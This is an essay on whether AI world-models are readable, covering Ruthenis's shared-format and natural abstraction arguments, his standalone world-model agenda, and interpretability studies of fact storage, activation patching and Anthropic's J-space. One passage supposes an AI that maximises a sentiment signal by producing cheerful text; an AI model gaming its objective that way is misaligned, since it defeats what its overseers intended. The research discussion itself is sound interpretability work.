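The Gooder Regulator Theorem, which Ruthenis uses to argue that AIs will have world-models at all, has the same gap. It determines what a system has to know but leaves open how that knowledge is arranged inside it. In his summary, the theorem shows that an optimal system must retain everything in its training data that bears on its decisions. A self-driving car can forget about planes overhead but has to learn about heavy clouds, because they mean rain.

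The argument from interfaces does help with the most extreme case, a network that scrambles its concepts with a one-way permutation. A planner has to use the concepts it receives, and it couldn't use scrambled ones. The planner must therefore have some way of reading the world-model that takes fairly little compute. Researchers still have to find that method, which can be very hard even if running it is easy.

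A common format does not guarantee natural concepts either. Suppose a network stores every concept as a hundred numbers, with the first ten always giving the kind of thing and the next ten its location. The planner and a researcher who has worked out the layout can both read every entry, but one of the entries could still be "things that were recently to the left of something red." Ruthenis uses the interface argument to support a consistent format, but he needs the natural abstraction hypothesis to conclude that people would recognise the concepts stored in it.

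He sometimes treats the two as one, as when he describes the NAH as a study of "efficient interface-building between minds and reality." Elsewhere in the sequel he separates them, listing how networks represent information as its own research problem. He compares the difference to that between breaking an encryption and translating a foreign language.

### Which concepts would researchers find?

Several replies to the sequel accepted that world-models might be readable but questioned whether they would contain the right concepts. One commenter pointed out that a world-model can divide up the same world in many ways. It might then contain several rough matches for a human concept, which the AI might weight differently, while other versions of the concept might be missing, depending on the AI's training. Finding a good goal would therefore require some control over how the AI learns its concepts,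 as well as interpreting the finished world-model.

Ruthenis agreed that an AI would learn only the kinds of abstraction it had a use for. But he thought the natural abstraction hypothesis (NAH) would straightforwardly fail if concepts could blend into one another along a continuum, and his post was "premised on the NAH working."

*Natural Abstractions* gives the example of a gear, which has a rotational velocity and a temperature. One could define endless blends of the two. The hypothesis includes the claim that most minds will use the two separate quantities and not the blends, although, as the paper notes, none of the existing theorems show this. If the claim is true, it solves the problem of the blends but not the problem of several sharp concepts that compete for the same human word. Ruthenis observes in the sequel that one can group people by country, by profession or by political movement,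 that all these groupings are useful, and that nobody can reconstruct "mathematician" from a set of nationalities. An engineer who looked for "what people want" might likewise find one version for consumers, another for voters and another for patients, each of them natural.

Another commenter noted that even a fairly strong version of the NAH doesn't make every concept in an AI understandable. The concept has to have a natural abstraction, the AI has to learn it faithfully instead of using a rough approximation, and people have to be able to understand it. The commenter thought all three conditions were reasonably likely to hold for common things like trees and dogs.

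The natural abstraction hypothesis may not hold for the concepts that matter most. One reader took it for granted for chairs, but was very pessimistic about "human values", and doubtful even about "humans" if the term had to cover people whose minds had been uploaded to computers. Many methods should work for chairs, given enough data. The best method the reader knew for values was to infer people's goals from their behaviour, which leaves far too many possible answers.

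Someone else replied that values are easy to find, because even tiny language models have a clear signal for whether a text is happy or sad about something. But that signal tracks whether a speaker sounds pleased, and people can sound pleased about things that are bad for them. An AI that maximised the signal might also just produce a lot of cheerful text.

Ruthenis did not expect "human values" to be a natural abstraction either. He thought researchers would more plausibly find corrigibility (roughly, accepting correction from people), the idea of doing what someone means, or the process of moral philosophy people use to work out their values. But he rejected the argument that values must be missing because they are complex, since human psychology is also complex and an advanced AI would have to learn it. A commenter on *The Plan* later raised a different doubt, that concepts such as love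 and humour may depend on the architecture of the mind that has them. They could then be natural for people but much less natural for an AI, even if the NAH holds for trees and gases.

### Building a readable world-model

In an early funding proposal on the crowdfunding site Manifund, Ruthenis planned to develop tools for interpreting the world-models that AIs learn. By 22 September 2025, when he published *Research Agenda*, he had turned to building a symbolic world-model instead, a project he calls Synthesizing Standalone World-Models. This model should be safe, powerful enough to help with problems like alignment, and organised so that people can navigate it. Reading it should be like learning a vast codebase and a new physics textbook at once.

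The plan relies on compression. If many low-level facts share some information, the shortest description states it once, at a higher level, and refers back to it. A good enough compressor should therefore find the world's abstractions. To keep the result readable, Ruthenis would measure the length of a description in a language people already know, such as Python. The compressor might use a language of its own, but it would first have to define that language in Python, and the shortest definition should be a chain of simple steps. Inserting a neural network would make the description much longer, because the compressor would have to spell out every parameter.

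This directly addresses the encoding problem. Ruthenis no longer has to hope that training will favour a readable format, because he builds the preference into the measure. Short code can still be hard to read, as it is when programmers compete to write the shortest possible program, and Ruthenis expects some of this. One reader objected that the plan needs a language in which everything compressible is also understandable. Ruthenis replied that his hope for the plan rested partly on the universe being understandable.

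Another commenter doubted that a world-model could be both powerful and readable, citing a theorem that Shane Legg published in 2006. It shows, roughly, that a computable predictor must be more complicated to handle more complicated sequences. Ruthenis answered that the theorem measures complexity by the length of the shortest program, and a long program doesn't have to be tangled. People can look up a Wikipedia article without holding all of Wikipedia in their heads. He is right about what the theorem shows. But Wikipedia is easy to use because people wrote it for other people, and its articles repeat a lot of information so that each makes sense alone. A maximally compressed world-model would repeat nothing, so a reader might have to look up many other definitions to understand one entry.

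Other commenters worried about what the world-model would contain. One thought it would need an agent's interests to direct its learning, because there is no end to what it could learn about things like the wrinkles in shirts. Ruthenis proposed directing it through the choice of training data instead. Another commenter argued that an accurate model of the world must include models of the agents in it, some of which might be dangerous. Choosing the training data was part of Ruthenis's answer to this too. He thought a model of biology or physics would be enough for some purposes.

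Some of the technical problems are circular. To learn an abstraction, the system needs many examples of the same underlying structure. But the front page of a newspaper is about different things every day, and the system must already know some abstractions to recognise which examples belong together. In September 2025 Ruthenis had only preliminary ideas about how to assemble suitable data.

His latest update on Manifund sets out five steps: define a well-structured world-model mathematically, specify an algorithm that extracts one from data, guarantee that the algorithm is safe, find a version that computers can run in a reasonable time, and write the code. He is still on the first step, which he considers probably the hardest, and expects to finish it in 2027. He gives himself a 50 percent chance of having the necessary theory by the end of that year and 80 percent by the end of 2028. The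 safety guarantee could require the general theory of agents that he had hoped to avoid. He also worries that the efficient version might depend on an insight as large as deep learning, and he wouldn't know where to look for it.

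## Have shared formats been found in trained language models?

The experiments most relevant to Ruthenis's post were designed to study how language models store facts, find answers in a text or reason before they reply, not to test the post. Their results still bear on his predictions about shared formats, separable modules and predictable edits, but support for one of these is not always support for the others. A network might use a shared format without having clear modules, and researchers might reliably edit a message that nobody can read.

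### Edits that work in one direction

In *World-Model Interpretability Is All We Need*, Ruthenis discussed some evidence that is awkward for his case. It comes from ROME, a 2022 method that changes a fact in a language model by adjusting the weights of a middle layer. After ROME changes the Eiffel Tower's location to Rome, the model writes about the tower as if it stood there, but doesn't mention it when a prompt is about Rome. *But is it really in Rome?*, a LessWrong post on the method's limits, adds that an edit to "cheese" doesn't carry over to "fromage". An edit to facts about The Rock also seems to do little when the prompt describes the actor without naming him.

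In a database with one record for each fact, changing a record changes the answer however the question is asked. ROME's failures are therefore evidence against a unified world-model, but only weak evidence, because the method may change just the path from a name to a fact. In that case, its failures reveal little about how the model arranges the facts themselves.

*LMs as Task-Specific Knowledge Bases* (Elhelo, Globerson and Geva, 2026) provides better evidence by following 230 facts, such as the capital of France, through 105 copies of the open model OLMo-3-7B saved during training. The researchers tested each fact in six ways, including open questions, gaps to fill in, multiple choice and true-or-false statements. If all six draw on one store, a model that can retrieve a fact through one kind of question should also be able to retrieve it through any other kind it is competent at answering.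 In 47.9 percent of 1,031 testable cases, the model could not do so by the expected stage of training. The figure was 50.3 percent for a larger model with 32 billion parameters.

Some of these failures probably reflect how well the model had learned the fact. To pass a multiple-choice question, it only has to rank Paris above three alternatives. Excluding transfers to true-or-false questions, facts that the model could only recognise carried over to another kind of question in 3 to 42 percent of cases, compared with 40 to 90 percent for facts that it could produce unaided. A single store in which some facts are held weakly could explain part of this gap, but it doesn't explain well why the model could produce many facts in one format and not in another.

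Elhelo and colleagues then searched four other models for small sets of neurons and attention heads (the components that bring in information from earlier words) that mattered for one fact in one kind of question. For countries' official languages in OLMo-2-7B, removing such a set reduced accuracy on its target by 29 to 89 percent. Accuracy on the same fact in other kinds of question, and on other facts in the same kind, changed by at most 8 percent. However, the search favored sets whose removal had little effect on anything else, so it would have missed any components that all the questions share. The result shows that the models have some separate components for each kind of question, but it doesn't rule out shared ones.

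The separate machinery makes facts harder to edit, because a correction made through open questions might leave the old answer in place for multiple choice, or the model might recover the old answer by reasoning in writing. In one test on landmarks, removing the set for a different kind of question reduced accuracy by at most 8 percent when the model answered directly, but by 11 to 31 percent when it wrote out its reasoning first. Written reasoning seems to draw on several of these sets at once.

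All of this concerns where a model stores facts in its weights, whereas Ruthenis's central claim is about the messages that parts of the network pass to each other in the activations. Even if a model keeps its facts in several separate stores, those stores could all receive queries in the same format.

### Moving a question into another story

In *Look Before You Leap*, Variengien and Winsor (2025) tested how models handle such requests. Their work is closer to Ruthenis's than the studies of stored facts are, and their December 2023 forum post about it links to his post.

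In one example, the first prompt contains a story set in Valencia and asks for the city, while the second contains a story about Bob in Paris and asks for the main character. The researchers used activation patching to copy the residual stream at the last word of the first prompt into the same place in the second. The model still answered "Bob" when they copied it at an early layer, and answered "Valencia" when they copied it at a late one. At a layer in between, it answered "Paris", applying the first prompt's question to the second prompt's story. Pythia-2.8b did this as often as it normally answered such questions correctly.

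They repeated the experiment on 18 models, with 125 million to 70 billion parameters, on tasks from six domains, including translation, factual recall and computer code. They considered only the 106 model-task pairs in which the model was already right more than 70 percent of the time. In 98 of them, after the transplant, the model gave the hybrid answer at least 70 percent of the probability it normally gives a correct answer. The transplant also worked when the question came before the story in one prompt and after it in the other, which suggests that the activation carried the question's meaning and not just its wording.

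This is good evidence for a consistent format, at least for simple requests, because the later layers respond to a request from another prompt as they would to one from their own. In Pythia-2.8b, the components in those layers behaved much as they did when the researchers wrote the first question after the second story.

An experiment by Variengien and Winsor also supports Ruthenis's expectation that changing a message on an interface will have predictable effects. They added misleading text to some stories, including a Russian sentence, repeated seven times, that named the wrong city. This reduced Pythia-12b's accuracy to 15.5 percent. Copying in the question from a clean prompt raised accuracy to 97.5 percent and didn't require knowing the right answers. It did little harm when there was no misleading text.

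But moving the request didn't require decoding it. The experiment shows that the later layers can use a request from elsewhere, but not which numbers mean "city" or how the model would combine "city" with a second condition. Every request in the study asked for a single attribute, so the results are consistent with either a composed format or a long numbered list.

The clean division between a stage that processes the question and a stage that retrieves the answer also disappeared when Variengien and Winsor looked at individual components. In Pythia-2.8b, which attention heads supplied the answer depended on superficial details of the prompt. One group of heads retrieved the city only when it had a particular name, such as Cusco. This is the kind of special case that qbolec found in database code. Someone who could read the request would know what the later layers had to retrieve, but would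 still have to work out how they retrieve it, possibly city by city. Variengien and Winsor treated this part of their work as preliminary because it covered one model and one kind of task.

### Reading activations as words

Gurnee and colleagues at Anthropic (2026) found the closest match to a shared format that people can read. Their paper, *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*, mainly studies Claude Sonnet 4.5, using a technique they call the Jacobian lens.

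Imagine changing the residual stream very slightly at one layer and recording how this affects the model's score for every word it could say, either immediately or later in the text. A change in one direction might make "spider" more likely. In a single prompt this could be a quirk of the context, so the researchers averaged the effects over a thousand prompts. If h is the residual stream at some layer, and h_final is the residual stream at the last layer, the lens for that layer is the matrix

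J = average of ∂h_final/∂h.

Multiplying an activation by J estimates what that activation would contribute to the last layer. The model's usual final step then turns the result into a ranked list of tokens, which are words or parts of words. Each token has its own direction at each layer. The J-space is the set of activations that researchers can build by adding together a few of these directions, usually no more than 25. Any activation can be split into a J-space part and a remainder.

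The lens avoids part of the encoding problem that the natural abstraction hypothesis leaves open. A model eventually has to produce words, which people can already read, however it mixes up its concepts internally. Researchers can undo some of the mixing by measuring each direction's average effect on words. They need a different matrix for each layer because the encoding changes with depth. Once they have calculated the matrices, they can read any number of new activations with almost no further computation, which is the kind of saving Ruthenis hoped for.

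### One swap, four answers

Gurnee and colleagues tested whether different parts of the model use the same representation by replacing the "France" direction in the model's activations with the "China" direction. They made the same edit for every question. Anthropic's *A global workspace in language models* (2026), a summary for general readers, reports that the swap changed four answers: the capital became Beijing, the language Chinese, the continent Asia and the currency the yuan. Anthropic argues that the edit would have changed at most one answer if the model had kept a separate copy of the country for each kind of question.

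This is compatible with the separate mechanisms that Elhelo and colleagues found. They studied the link from France to Paris, whereas the swap replaced "France" before the model used any such link, so one shared message could trigger several separate lookups.

The example about France was unusually successful, though. Across 16 kinds of question about countries, months, animals and numbers, the swap made the intended answer the model's first choice in 76 of 192 trials, or 40 percent. Doubling the strength of the swap raised this to 101. Swaps worked best for countries and poorly for numbers, and most failures occurred when the original concept was only weakly present in the J-space. The model may handle small numbers elsewhere, or it may represent them in directions that don't match their words.

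The researchers also compared the J-space with everything outside it. They asked the model to think of something in a category, such as a sport, and then name it. Before it answered, they replaced either the J-space part of its chosen concept or the remainder with the corresponding part of another concept, at the same strength. The new item reached the model's five most likely answers in 59 percent of trials when they swapped the J-space part and in 5 percent when they swapped the remainder, even though the J-space part made up only 6 or 7 percent of the concept's variance. Some difference is to be expected, because the lens selects directions for their effect on what the model says.

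A test of silent reasoning is more informative. To answer how many legs the animal that spins webs has, the model has to identify the spider without naming it. Replacing "spider" with "ant" inside the model changes the answer from 8 to 6. Over 90 questions of this kind, swapping the J-space part of the hidden step produced the intended answer in 61 percent of trials. Swapping the rest of the hidden step produced it in 28 percent, but this fell to 6 percent when the researchers stopped the concept from re-entering the J-space. The rest therefore seems to exert most of its influence through the J-space.

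If many parts of the model use this format, they should have strong connections to it. Anthropic reports that far more components read from and write to J-space directions than ordinary ones, about a hundred times as many in some parts of the network. It also found that the next feed-forward block amplifies J-space directions up to about ten times as strongly as random ones. Some amplification is expected because the lens picks out directions that affect the output. Stronger evidence comes from an experiment in which the researchers planted a concept in the model's activations and asked the model what it detected. Disabling the 1 percent of attention heads in the middle layers that specialise most in relaying J-space content reduced the rate of correct reports from 54 percent to 9 percent. Disabling the same number of random heads did not reduce it.

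### Fluent Spanish without the word "Spanish"

Gurnee and colleagues estimate that the J-space never accounts for more than 10 percent of the variance in the model's activations, and it has little readable content in the first third of the layers.

Many tasks bypass the J-space. The researchers gave the model passages in Spanish and swapped "Spanish" for "French" in the J-space. When asked which language the passage was in, the model answered French, and when asked for a famous author in that language, it named Victor Hugo instead of García Márquez. But when asked to continue the passage, it kept writing fluent Spanish, and it still noticed a French sentence inserted into the Spanish. The model must also have represented the language somewhere else, in a form that the swap did not affect.

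In a similar test, the model tracked the length of a line of text well enough to break lines in the right place, but no numbers appeared in the J-space while it did so. Numbers appeared when the researchers asked for the length, and swapping them then changed the answer. So the model can represent the same information in the shared format for one task but not for another.

This is a problem for Ruthenis's prediction that the world-model has a consistent format "in its entirety", but not for the weaker version of the argument. The case for a common format was strongest where the model can't predict which of its parts will need the information, and the J-space seems to matter most in such tasks. Suppressing its strongest contents reduced performance on two-step questions almost to zero, while scores on sentiment classification and multiple-choice tests barely changed.

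Even within the J-space, researchers have learned more about individual concepts than about the rules for combining them. For example, a readout of "spider", "legs" and "eight" doesn't show how the three are related. Gurnee and colleagues think the model may arrange concepts into relations or roles that the lens can't detect. The efficiency Ruthenis hoped for depends on rules for combining concepts.

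The evidence for modules is weaker still. The researchers named their paper after global workspace theory, in which the brain has many specialised processors that share selected information through a common channel. They found something like this channel but no obviously separable input processors, and they don't claim that the rest of the network consists of self-contained modules.

Anthropic invited Stanislas Dehaene and Lionel Naccache to assess the work. Ruthenis had cited Dehaene's account of consciousness in favour of a unified world-model. In *Does Claude possess a conscious global workspace?*, Dehaene and Naccache (2026) called the work "a landmark in consciousness research". They were impressed that a workspace had emerged although nobody had built one into the model or trained for it directly, and suggested that brains and machines may converge on this solution to the problem of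 flexible thought.

Dehaene and Naccache also listed differences from the brain. Their theory predicts dedicated workspace neurons with long connections, whereas the J-space consists of directions in the same units that carry everything else. Sorting neurons into groups, as in a quotient graph, would therefore probably miss this interface. The brain also sustains its workspace through feedback loops, which a transformer lacks within a single pass. About 25 J-space directions can be active at once, but later tests suggested that they represent only about six coherent ideas. Dehaene and Naccache initially thought that sudden, all-or-nothing entry into the workspace had not yet been demonstrated. Anthropic then ran further tests with ambiguous inputs, and the later layers quickly settled on one interpretation.

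### Shared or private?

A successful swap shows that several computations can use one representation, but doesn't rule out that a set of private interfaces would describe the model better. Ma, Luo and colleagues (2026), in *Hidden APIs in Language Models*, compared these possibilities directly. (An API is the interface through which one program uses another.)

The researchers gave models the beginning of a problem, such as a set of relations between people or the state of a small program. They recorded the activation before choosing what to ask, so that it could not be tailored to a particular question. They then ran many continuations from the same point, which might query a relation, invert it, or combine it with another. Finally, they tried to compress the activations in four ways and predict the models' responses from the results.

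They scored each method by its description length. Suppose you want to send a colleague all of the model's responses. You could send a rule for predicting them, followed by whatever the rule gets wrong. A better rule leaves less to correct, but a more complicated rule takes longer to send. The best description has the shortest total. The scores are in nats, a unit of information equal to about 1.44 bits:

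| Interface | How it encodes the activation | Qwen2.5-1.5B | Llama-3-8B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shared | One code for every operation | 1.292 | 1.187 |
| Local | A separate code for each operation | 1.508 | 1.481 |
| Mixture | Some shared codes and some separate ones | 1.672 | 1.594 |
| Distributed | Information spread over many components | 1.981 | 1.863 |

The shared interface scored better than the next-best candidate by 0.216 nats in Qwen and 0.294 in Llama. All four candidates reproduced the models' responses about equally well, so the advantage came almost entirely from the shared interface's shorter description. That alone doesn't establish that the models use a shared code, because one code naturally takes less to describe than six. Ma and colleagues therefore blocked the paths through the network that matched the shared code. This removed about 75 percent of the effect they were studying,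 while blocking similar paths that didn't match it removed 15 percent.

They also checked the method on 16 small transformers built with known interfaces, four of each kind. It identified 14 correctly, but it wrongly classified one of the 12 networks without a shared interface as "shared". With only 12 such networks, that one mistake meant an error rate of 8.3 percent, so the method failed to stay within the researchers' own limit of 5 percent.

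The method recognised every network with a shared, mixed or distributed interface, but it misclassified two of the four with local interfaces, calling one shared and the other a mixture. Local interfaces were also the closest competing explanation in both real models, so the method is least reliable on the comparison that matters most for Ruthenis's claim. The codes transferred worst when the researchers fitted them to two families of problem and tested them on a third. A format that holds across many operations on a set of relations may not be the one the model uses for a computer program.
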